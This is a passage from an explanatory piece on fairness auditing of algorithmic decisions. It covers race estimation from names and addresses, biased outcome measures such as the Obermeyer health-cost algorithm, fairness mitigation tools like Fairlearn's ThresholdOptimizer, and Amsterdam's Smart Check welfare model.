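The exception permits a company to use sensitive data, but the company must still get the data from people who may not want to provide it. The duty to delete the data could also make long-term monitoring harder, because the company may have to collect it again to check whether a gap has returned.

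### Estimating race from a name and an address

US agencies and researchers often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address. Health researchers developed it, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later used it to support a case against Ally Bank over car loans. The case led to a $98 million settlement, and critics questioned whether estimated race was a sound basis for such a penalty. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York are now considering tests based on inferred race, according to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026).

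BISG uses Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of new evidence. For race r, surname s and area g:

P(r given s and g) = P(r given s) × P(g given r) ÷ the sum of this product over all races

Suppose a bank has a customer named Marlow. The figures below are invented, but the real ones come from the US census.

| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people named Marlow | 60% | 35% | 5% |
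| Number living in the customer's area, per 100,000 members of the group nationwide | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Product of share and number | 1.2 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Product ÷ total of 4.9 | 24% | 71% | 4% |

From the surname alone, the customer is most likely white. The address changes the estimate because a Black person is five times as likely as a white person to live in that area.

The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This is often untrue, for example because relatives with the same surname live near one another. A common extension, BIFSG, also uses the first name and makes a similar assumption about it.

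Xin and colleagues compared the race that BIFSG estimated as most likely for each of 1.85 million North Carolina voters with the race the voter had reported. The two matched for 81% of voters. Of the voters whom the method labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black. But it labelled only 65% of the voters who had reported being Black as Black, and 32% of them as white.

*STRATA* (2025), which proposes a replacement for BISG, reports that BISG mislabelled 15% of voters in Florida. Those it mislabelled as white were often people from racial minorities living in affluent neighbourhoods. If affluent people also get loans more easily, these errors are related to the outcome that an auditor wants to compare.

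### Thresholds and weights

An auditor can use the probabilities to estimate the gap between groups in two ways. Thresholding assigns a person to a group if that group's probability is high enough, and leaves out everyone else. Weighting splits each person between groups, so the customer named Marlow would count as 0.71 of a Black customer and 0.24 of a white one.

Chen and colleagues show how both methods can go wrong in a city with two neighbourhoods. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The auditor knows only where people live. With a threshold of 50%, everyone in the rich neighbourhood gets the label A and everyone in the poor one gets the label B. The table shows the gap in approval rates under three lending policies, in percentage points. (The last policy is an invented addition to their examples.)

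| Lending policy | True gap | Thresholding | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the rich neighbourhood, nobody in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Rich neighbourhood: approve 70% of A, 80% of B. Poor neighbourhood: 20% of A, 30% of B | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Both neighbourhoods: approve 80% of A, 50% of B | 30 | 12 | 5 |

When approval depends only on the neighbourhood, thresholding overstates the gap because it puts some people in the wrong group. It counts the 30 members of B in the rich neighbourhood, who all get loans, as members of A, and the 30 members of A in the poor neighbourhood, who are all rejected, as members of B.

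The policy in the last row discriminates most directly, yet weighting nearly hides it. The auditor sees only that the lender approved 71% of people in one neighbourhood and 59% in the other, and can't see that neighbours from different groups were treated differently. For weighting, Chen and colleagues derive the error in each group's approval rate, given enough data:

estimated rate − true rate = −(average covariance between membership and approval within neighbourhoods) ÷ (group's share of the population)

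Covariance measures how far two things vary together. In the last row, the covariance for group A is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.063 in both neighbourhoods. Because A makes up half the population, the error in its estimated approval rate is 0.063 / 0.5 = 0.126, or 12.6 points. The estimate is that much too low for A, at 67.4%, and that much too high for B, at 62.6%, so the estimated gap is about 5 points instead of 30.

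Weighting understates the gap if members of the advantaged group fare better with the lender than their neighbours from the other group, overstates it if they fare worse, and is accurate if they fare equally well. Neighbours fare equally well whenever a model makes the decisions without using race and the proxy includes all the model's inputs, but surname and address rarely cover everything a lending model uses.

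Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included applicants' reported race. They estimated race from census tracts alone, because the public data contain no surnames. Thresholding overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them.

The overstatement arose mainly because Black and Hispanic applicants got loans less often in areas where their own group predominated. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the error and left 63% of applicants unlabelled, up from 6.5%. The lower threshold did better only because two opposite errors partly cancelled out, so it might not do better on other data.

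Xin and colleagues found a similar overstatement in car insurance. They assigned each North Carolina voter the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. Premiums were $2.66 higher for Black voters than for white voters when the comparison used reported race, and $3.42 higher when it used estimated race.

Mislabelling alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71, because it puts people of different races in the same estimated group. But the errors were also related to where people lived and to local premiums, and this increased the gap by more than the mixing reduced it. After adjustment for age, sex and local economic conditions, the gap was $1.74 with reported race and $2.27 with estimated race.

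In these data, voters of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code always have the same premium, so the setting resembles that of the lender that considers only the neighbourhood. If an insurer charged Black drivers more than their white neighbours, an audit based on estimated race could err in the opposite direction.

### When the data fix only a range

Kallus and colleagues argue that in most cases an auditor shouldn't report the gap between groups as a single number. The auditor typically has one dataset with decisions and addresses, and another, such as a census, with race and addresses. Nothing links an individual's race to the decision about them, so different gaps can fit both datasets equally well.

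The lender from the earlier example approves 80% of A and 50% of B. In the rich neighbourhood, the auditor knows that 70 of the 100 people belong to A and that 71 of the 100 got loans. Anywhere from 41 to all 70 members of A could have got loans, since the 30 members of B can account for at most 30 of the 71. In the poor neighbourhood, with 30 members of A and 59 loans, anywhere from none to all 30 could have got one.

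In total, the lender approved between 41 and 100 of the 100 members of A, and the rest of the 130 loans went to B. The gap in approval rates could be anything from 48 points in favour of B to 70 points in favour of A. Kallus and colleagues call this range the partial identification set, and they prove that it can't be narrowed without an assumption or information beyond a larger sample from the same neighbourhoods.

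The range shrinks to a single value if the proxy perfectly predicts either the group or the decision. Only a gap of 40 points fits the data for the lender that approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The gap could be anything from 14 points in favour of B to 94 in favour of A for the lender that slightly favours B among people in the same neighbourhood.

Kallus and colleagues calculated such ranges for 14,903 mortgage applications, using applicants' county, income or both as proxies for race. The ranges comparing each race with the others contained the true gap, but all were wide, and the data could not rule out a gap of zero. These proxies are weaker than BISG because counties are large and the data contain no surnames. A lender with names and full addresses might get a narrower range.

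A range can still be informative. The researchers examined an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,891 patients. As proxies, they used genetic variants that are related to both race and the correct dose. The whole range for one gap in true positive rates was on the same side of zero. They could therefore establish, without knowing any individual patient's race, that among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm recommended one less often for Asian patients than for others.

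### Assumptions that give a single answer

An auditor who needs a single estimate has to add an assumption that the data can't confirm. Weighting by estimated race probabilities assumes that race makes no difference to the decision among people with the same surname and address. That is a strange assumption for a discrimination audit, because it rules out unequal treatment of otherwise similar neighbours from the start.

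A newer method, BIRDiE, makes a different assumption: among people of the same race in the same area, surname makes no difference to the decision. Differences between surnames then reveal differences between races. Suppose that in one neighbourhood, the lender approves 74% of people whose surname gives them an 80% chance of belonging to A, and 56% of people whose surname gives them a 20% chance. If a and b are the approval rates for the two groups, then:

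0.8a + 0.2b = 74%

0.2a + 0.8b = 56%

The solution is a = 80% and b = 50%, which are the true rates for the lender in the last row of the table. But the method fails if loan officers react to the surname itself, or if surnames are related to something else that affects loan decisions, such as family wealth.

*ℓBISG* (2026) combines BIRDiE with a new way to estimate race, which uses lists of names associated with each group instead of census figures on how common each name is in each group. In tests on voter files from Florida and North Carolina, the method performed as well as standard BISG. The paper also applies it to religious sects in Lebanon, which suggests that such audits could cover groups that have no census table of names.

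Estimating missing race data does not always make comparisons between groups more accurate. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) examined US health records in which some patients' race was recorded late. An early analysis of high blood pressure in Arkansas would have found almost no gap between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients, but the missing race entries distorted that comparison. Filling them in with BIFSG, which estimates race from names and location, did not reliably help and often overstated how common a condition was in minority groups.

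Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, argue that auditors can use several inaccurate proxies if they correct for the errors. Suppose two equally large groups have a true gap of 20 points, and a proxy identifies the group correctly 70% of the time, with errors unrelated to the model's predictions. Each estimated group then contains 30% of people from the other group, which reduces the measured gap to 8 points:

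measured gap = true gap × (1 − 0.3 − 0.3)

An auditor who knew the error rates could divide 8 by 0.4 and recover the true gap. Zhu and colleagues estimate the error rates without knowing anyone's group, using how often different proxies agree. If two proxies are each right 70% of the time and err independently, they agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Working backwards from 58% gives an accuracy of 70%, provided the proxies are better than chance. In general, error rates also differ between groups, and the method then needs three proxies.

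Zhu and colleagues also see an ethical advantage in weak proxies, because an inaccurate guess reveals less about a person. They suggest adding random errors to proxies that are too accurate. This would protect individuals while still letting auditors compare groups, as long as the correction for proxy errors works.

The correction depends on the proxies making independent errors, which is hard to arrange. A test on the COMPAS criminal-justice data used three programs that guess race from names, with an average accuracy of 69%. An unusual name could mislead all three at once. Without correction, the estimated gaps in selection rates for seven models were wrong by 41% to 51% of the true gap. The better version of the correction reduced this error to between 11% and 31%. A second version, which estimated the error rates separately for each prediction, did slightly worse than no correction for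 two of the models.

Correcting the estimates doesn't always help when the proxy is already fairly good. In an experiment with photographs of faces, the version of the correction that worked best on COMPAS increased the error in the selection-rate gap from 7% to 21% when the proxies were 82% accurate. But leaving the estimates uncorrected can lead a company to choose the less fair model. In another comparison on the COMPAS data, the proxy labels made random forests look fairer than decision trees, although the decision trees were fairer.

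### When cost stands in for illness

The recorded outcome can be wrong even if everyone's race is on record. The best-known example is an algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which offers extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Optum sells the algorithm, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. By industry estimates, tools of this kind assess about 200 million people a year.

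In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the algorithm's use at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They had algorithm scores, insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

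The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year. The hospital treated this prediction as a measure of health need. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

The researchers then compared the scores with patients' health. At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

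The explanation was that Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but some may have found it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work. Distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors may also have reduced the care that Black patients received. An algorithm that accurately predicted costs would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

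To estimate the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients in the top 3% from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a working algorithm would have to predict.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested the effect of changing the target. They trained new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models used the same kind of input but predicted different outcomes.

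| | Model predicting total cost | Model predicting active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of the top 3% | 14.1% | 26.7% |
| Share of all costs accounted for by the top 3% | 16.5% | 12.1% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, although the model still didn't use race. The model became somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which would matter to a health system whose main aim was to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programmes don't reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent sudden declines in health, so illness seems the better target.

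Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each score band, the figure would have been 18.3%. If it had instead chosen the patients in each band with the most predicted chronic conditions, the figure would have been 26.9%.

The new target, a count of chronic conditions, may still understate the needs of people who see doctors less often, because a condition appears in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true difference in health was larger than the researchers found.

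### Equal error rates against a biased record

A model can satisfy equalized odds, measured against recorded diagnoses, and still be much worse at finding people who need help in one group than in another. Suppose two groups each have 100 people, of whom 50 are ill. Doctors have diagnosed all 50 ill people in group A but only 25 of the 50 in group B. The model treats undiagnosed ill people like healthy people.

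| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Actually ill | 50 | 50 |
| Recorded as ill | 50 | 25 |
| Selected among those recorded as ill | 40/50 = 80% | 20/25 = 80% |
| Selected among those recorded as healthy | 10/50 = 20% | 15/75 = 20% |
| Selected among those actually ill | 40/50 = 80% | 25/50 = 50% |
| Selected among those actually healthy | 10/50 = 20% | 10/50 = 20% |

The equalized odds difference calculated from the records is zero, but the model detects 80% of ill people in group A and only 50% in group B.

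Now suppose a better model also finds 80% of the ill people in group B, including 20 of the 25 whom doctors missed. These 20 people would count as false positives, raising the recorded false positive rate for group B to 30/75, or 40%. The toolkit would report a 20-point gap, and the model would fail the test even though it treats the groups equally.

The original model selects 50% of group A and 35% of group B, which hints at the problem. But the recorded base rates are 50% and 25%, which would seem to explain the entire gap. Only someone who knew that the groups were equally ill would see that the difference in base rates came from missed diagnoses.

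Arrest data have a similar problem when they are used as a proxy for crime. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 who commit a drug offence, but police patrol one group's neighbourhood more heavily. They arrest 40% of the offenders there and 20% in the other neighbourhood, so the recorded base rates are 8% and 4%. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups. It would still label 80 people high risk in the more heavily patrolled group and 40 in the other, although 200 people in each had broken the law.

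Past arrests can also be model inputs, so the same policing may affect both the predictions and the recorded outcomes used to check them. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, 2020, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*) warns that the number of someone's previous offences can reflect racial bias in policing. The distortion is probably greater for drug offences, which police often discover through patrols and searches, than for crimes that victims report. COMPAS data alone can't show how much of the difference in recorded reoffending comes from policing, because they record arrests but not undetected crimes.

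Kusner and Loftus also give an example where the outcome is recorded accurately but reflects injustice. If employers discriminate against disabled people, some will have trouble repaying loans. A lender can satisfy equal opportunity by approving the same share of disabled and non-disabled people among those who would repay. This does nothing for people who can't repay because an employer refused to hire them, and more accurate records wouldn't help them either. Kusner and Loftus suggest modelling what repayment would have been without the discrimination, but they acknowledge that different causal models can fit the same data.

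### Does the record measure the right thing?

Before using an outcome, developers can question its construct validity. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach adapted this idea to algorithmic fairness, and Fairlearn's user guide summarises their approach in seven parts. The last column of the table below applies these parts to the hospital's use of cost as a measure of health need.

| Type of validity | Question | Cost as a measure of health need |
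|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measurements look plausible? | Yes, since sicker patients usually cost more |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | No, because it leaves out untreated illness and depends on access to care |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other accepted measures? | Broadly, but Black patients cost less at the same level of illness |
| Discriminant | Is it related to other concepts only in the ways it should be? | No, because it varies with race among equally ill patients |
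| Predictive | Does it predict other relevant outcomes? | Fairly well across all patients |
| Hypothesis | Does it raise questions worth investigating? | Yes, such as why equally ill patients receive different amounts of care |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Fewer Black patients get extra care than their health would justify |

Cost and illness are highly correlated across all patients, so a developer who ran only an overall check could reasonably have concluded that cost was a good substitute for illness. Researchers found the problem when they compared the two measures separately for each race.

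Content validity also requires agreement on what the concept means. "Health need" could mean how ill someone is or how much the programme would help them. The two may differ, since some very ill patients may gain little from extra appointments. Obermeyer and colleagues used illness partly because health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most, but neither cost nor a count of chronic conditions directly measures that benefit.

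A fairness toolkit doesn't distinguish between estimated and reported races, and Fairlearn's MetricFrame will calculate a gap from either. Its confidence intervals reflect the number of people in the sample, but not the chance that their labels are wrong. With a large dataset, an auditor could therefore get a narrow interval around the wrong gap.

A toolkit can still help if the user supplies more data. An auditor can repeat the calculation with different thresholds for estimated race, or compare estimated race with self-reported race for a sample of volunteers. The auditor can also check the same predictions against a different measure of the outcome. The hospital's analysts would have seen little sign of the problem if they had used costs as the outcome, but with a measure of illness from the medical records, the same software could have shown them that the algorithm was missing more of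 the sick patients who were Black.

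## What happens when a toolkit is used to close a gap?

Toolkits have three types of mitigation algorithm. Pre-processing algorithms change the data, in-processing algorithms change how the model is trained, and post-processing algorithms change a finished model's decisions.

### Changing the weight of each record

CorrelationRemover is a form of pre-processing that shifts the values of features. Reweighting, another form, leaves the records unchanged but makes some count more in training. Each record's weight is the number of records with the same group and outcome that would be expected if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published the method in 2012, and AIF360 includes it.

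Suppose the hiring company's training records have the same make-up as its 300 test files. Of the 300 people, 140 had good evaluations, or 46.7%. At that rate, 46.7 of the 100 women would have had good evaluations, but only 40 did, so the record of each of those 40 women gets a weight of 46.7/40, or 1.17. Weighting the other records the same way gives both sexes a base rate of 46.7%. Clues to an applicant's sex become less useful for predicting the outcome, but the model may still select men and women at different rates.

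The reductions method of Alekh Agarwal and colleagues, which Fairlearn was originally built to provide, acts during training. The company sets a limit on the gap and wants the most accurate model that stays within it. Standard training software can't handle such a limit, but most of it can handle weights. The method therefore replaces the limit with a penalty, λ, and looks for the model with the lowest total of:

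errors + λ × 300 × (men's selection rate − women's selection rate)

Because there are 200 men and 100 women, each recommended man adds 1.5λ to this total and each recommended woman subtracts 3λ. If λ is 0.1, these amounts are 0.15 and 0.30. Recommending a man with a good evaluation avoids an error, which is worth 1, but adds 0.15, so his record gets a weight of 0.85. Recommending a woman with a good evaluation avoids an error and also subtracts 0.30, so her record gets a weight of 1.30.

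| | Records | Weight in reweighting | Weight in reductions, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, good evaluation | 100 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Men, poor evaluation | 100 | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| Women, good evaluation | 40 | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| Women, poor evaluation | 60 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

The algorithm trains a model with these weights and measures its gap. It raises the penalty if the gap is over the limit, lowers it if the gap is under, and trains again. Microsoft says this usually takes 10 to 20 rounds. A penalty above one third would make the weight for women with poor evaluations negative, so the algorithm instead trains the model as if those women had good evaluations.

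Fairlearn's main version, ExponentiatedGradient, keeps several trained models and picks one at random for each prediction. A simpler version, GridSearch, trains one model for each penalty on a list and lets the user choose among the models. Both require data on people's sex during training, but not when the company uses the model on new applicants.

### Two thresholds for one job

Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, based on a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, applies a separate threshold to the model's scores for each group, without retraining the model. It chooses the most accurate combination of thresholds that satisfies the parity condition.

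The hiring company's threshold of 0.5 gives true positive rates of 80% for men and 60% for women. Suppose the company wants to make these equal. The people affected are those with scores near the threshold. (These counts are again invented.)

| | Good evaluation | Poor evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Men scoring 0.6 to 0.7 | 10 | 5 |
| Men scoring 0.5 to 0.6 | 10 | 8 |
| Women scoring 0.4 to 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
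| Women scoring 0.3 to 0.4 | 4 | 8 |

Three pairs of thresholds close the gap completely.

| Thresholds | True positive rates (men, women) | Men recommended | Women recommended | Correct predictions out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.5 for both | 80%, 60% | 100 | 30 | 238 |
| Men 0.5, women 0.3 | 80%, 80% | 100 | 52 | 232 |
| Men 0.6, women 0.4 | 70%, 70% | 82 | 40 | 234 |
| Men 0.7, women 0.5 | 60%, 60% | 67 | 30 | 231 |

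ThresholdOptimizer would choose thresholds of 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women, which give the most correct predictions of the three. Ten women gain a recommendation, and four of them would do well in the job. Eighteen men lose one, and ten of them would have done well. The gap is also zero in the last row, where no woman gains a recommendation and 33 men lose one, so someone who saw only the gap could not tell these outcomes apart.

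Equalized odds is harder to reach because a single threshold has to match both the true and false positive rates across groups. If the model ranks men more accurately than women, there may be no threshold for men that matches both of the women's rates. The algorithm then makes some decisions about men at random, which raises their error rates to the women's level. Two men with identical files could get different decisions, and so could one man who applied twice.

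### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use "levelling down" to describe narrowing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. Their example is a program that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers could first reclassify as high risk the Black patients whose "low risk" predictions were least certain, which would catch more cancers but also lead to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remained, they could close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. This second step would miss more cancers among white patients without helping Black patients.

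The hiring company's new thresholds have the same flaw. If the company lowered the women's threshold to 0.4 and left the men's at 0.5, the same ten women would gain a recommendation and no man would lose one. It would also make 236 correct predictions, two more than with the thresholds ThresholdOptimizer chose. The men's losses under those thresholds only remove the ten-point gap that would otherwise remain.

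To see how common this is, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the example code from Fairlearn's quick-start guide, which uses ExponentiatedGradient on US census records. They made the decision trees deeper and tried three parity conditions. Each time, the algorithm narrowed the gap by both raising the worse-off group's rate and lowering the better-off group's. Reweighting in AIF360 had the same effect on a set of German credit records.

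They don't consider this a fault in the software. A parity condition requires two rates to be equal but doesn't specify their level, so an algorithm that also maximises accuracy will change the decisions it can change with the least loss of accuracy. Those are the uncertain cases, which occur in both groups. Raising the worse-off group all the way to the other's level would mean changing predictions that are more likely to be right.

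Sometimes every group ends up worse off. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied ThresholdOptimizer to a model that predicts which borrowers will default. The original model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, close to perfect parity. But the share of borrowers flagged had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Part of the increase came from a change in the definition of accuracy, because Narla had set ThresholdOptimizer to give defaulters and non-defaulters equal importance and the original model had no such setting.

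Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates in place of parity. The hiring company could require a true positive rate of at least 70% for each sex, which it could meet with the 0.5 and 0.4 thresholds. Minimum rates suit cancer screening, where a clinic can often scan more people, but they work less well when places are limited. If the company can interview only 130 people, the number it originally recommended, it can't add ten women without dropping ten other applicants. Women then gain the places that men lose, so this isn't "levelling down".

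### Which method costs the least accuracy?

Researchers have often assumed that in-processing gives the best balance of accuracy and parity, because the training algorithm can pursue both at once. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still gives this balance as the main advantage of in-processing. In-processing also seems to be the most popular approach in practice. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) reports that 44.8% of the GitHub projects it examined used in-processing, 37.9% used pre-processing, and fewer used post-processing.

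Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested the assumption with 11,000 models on six datasets, most from the US census. (Hardt also co-authored the threshold method.) They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing because researchers usually required it to reach exact parity while allowing other methods a small gap, and often gave the other methods a better underlying model.

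Cruz and Hardt fixed the first problem by writing a version of the threshold method that allows a chosen gap. They fixed the second by "unprocessing" each finished model, which means choosing new group thresholds to maximize accuracy, without regard to parity. This shows how good the model's scores are without the fairness constraint. They then took the most accurate model on each dataset and adjusted its thresholds for every level of equalized odds. The adjusted models matched or beat every other model they had trained, within the margin of error. ExponentiatedGradient took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model of the same kind.

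In theory, this is expected when a model's scores are close to the best possible estimates, because choosing thresholds for those scores is then close to the best way to equalize error rates. Modern methods probably produce such scores on tables of census data. It is less certain that they do so on images or text, which Cruz and Hardt did not test. On three of the five main datasets, the most accurate model had been trained with a fairness method, so those methods sometimes produced better scores.

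*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) compared seven mitigation methods on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive feature, training 5,440 models. No method was consistently best, and the rankings changed from one dataset to another. Many interventions changed accuracy or parity by at most 0.01. This doesn't contradict Cruz and Hardt, because they adjusted the best of a thousand models, while Simson and colleagues applied group thresholds to a plain logistic regression. But the newer results do suggest that a team that picks a method from a toolkit and runs it once shouldn't expect much improvement. Combining methods doesn't seem to help either. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), models that used both in-processing and post-processing generally performed between models that used only one.

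Narla tested ThresholdOptimizer on 21 combinations of model and dataset. The algorithm narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the original gap was above 0.2, and widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where the original gap was below 0.05. Narla concludes that developers should check the size of a gap before trying to close it. That is sensible, but the evidence for harm is weak, since one of the three increases was from 0.018 to 0.019 and the largest was from 0.009 to 0.031.

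Of the five failures among the larger gaps, four came from datasets with tiny groups, including one with a single Native American defendant in the test data. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people, the gap narrowed in all four. The fifth came from a random forest, a type of model that can almost memorise its training data. Its scores on that data were a poor guide to its scores on new people, so thresholds chosen from them worked badly. Choosing the thresholds on separate data cut the gap from 0.235 to 0.007.

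### A credit model with a smaller gap

Microsoft and the accounting firm EY tried Fairlearn on more than 300,000 loan applications, 8% of which had ended in default. *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit* (Dudík, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that rejects applicants whose predicted risk of default is too high. The model's errors differed between men and women, even though sex was not an input. The team tried ThresholdOptimizer and GridSearch, aiming for equalized odds.

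| | Original model | Separate thresholds | GridSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women rejected, of those who would repay | 27% | 31% | 32% |
| Men rejected, of those who would repay | 35% | 31% | 33% |
| Women approved, of those who would default | 37% | 34% | 32% |
| Men approved, of those who would default | 31% | 35% | 33% |
| Average of the two error rates | 32% | 32% | 32% |

Both methods cut the equalized odds difference from 8 percentage points to 1, with no statistically significant change in the average error. The team used that average as a proxy for the lender's costs, assuming that a bad loan costs 11.5 times as much as a rejected good customer. A single threshold for everyone could not have done as well, because any threshold that kept the average error below 34% left a gap of at least 6 points.

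So the lender lost almost nothing, but some applicants were worse off. Compared with the original model, separate thresholds rejected about 40 more of every 1,000 women who would have repaid and approved about 40 more of every 1,000 such men. GridSearch rejected about 50 more of these women and approved only 20 more of these men. Both methods also approved fewer women who would have defaulted, which may have spared those women debt collection and a damaged credit record. Whether this was an improvement depends on how one weighs a refused loan against a default, and Dudík and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed these harms were the same for both sexes.

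### Can a company legally use group thresholds?

A US lender could not use the separate thresholds. Dudík and colleagues note that the method needs each applicant's sex at the time of the decision, and that using it is illegal under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The hiring company would probably have the same problem, because since 1991 US law has barred employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment-related tests.

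In law, disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. A man who scores 0.55 would get the company's recommendation if he were a woman. It is hard to call that anything but different treatment by sex, even though its purpose is to equalize results.

Supporters of training-time methods reply that their methods avoid this problem. A model trained with GridSearch has one threshold and no information about an applicant's sex beyond what the other features reveal, so two applicants with identical features always get the same score.

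Zachary Lipton and colleagues object that if the other features identify a person's sex, a sufficiently flexible model can in effect apply a different rule to each sex. Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found strong evidence in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* that neural networks do this. When they trained networks to satisfy demographic parity, the networks' final layers separated people by the protected attribute, although that attribute was not an input.

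Inferring sex from other features can also be less accurate than using it openly. A woman whose file resembles a typical man's may be scored as if she were a man and miss the benefit meant for women. Training also still uses sex. In the example above, a good evaluation counted for 1.30 in a woman's record and 0.85 in a man's. Dudík and colleagues accept that this "might be legally problematic" and describe the question as unsettled. Fairlearn's version of the case study, *Credit Loan Decisions*, covers fairness but not legal compliance.

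The law therefore discourages the method that did best in Cruz and Hardt's comparison, and favours methods that may do something similar less visibly. The distinction is defensible, because a rule that doesn't use sex as an input is harder to abuse. But leaving sex out doesn't guarantee that the model treats men and women alike.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

The credit study used past applications, and nobody's loan depended on the result. Amsterdam went further with Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications for city staff to investigate. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined it with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The city gave the reporters the model and ran their tests on its confidential data.

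An investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits, and it can delay payments. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Smart Check scored each application using 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. Its developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

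The city first ran the model on old applications, and staff checked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results by nationality.

| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 14% | 18% |
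| Wrongly flagged, of those with sound applications | 26% | 44% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 40% | 33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare better on the measure in the last row and Dutch applicants fare better on the other three, so the metrics conflict as they did in the COMPAS dispute. The city chose the second row as its test because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

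The developers then reweighted the training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. They did the reverse for sound applications. In a new test on the old applications, the gap by nationality nearly disappeared. The city stated in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

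The reweighting narrowed the gap in how often people were wrongly flagged, but it substantially widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. The original model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the reweighting widened that gap too. The city had not checked for it.

In 2023, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that deserved a closer look.

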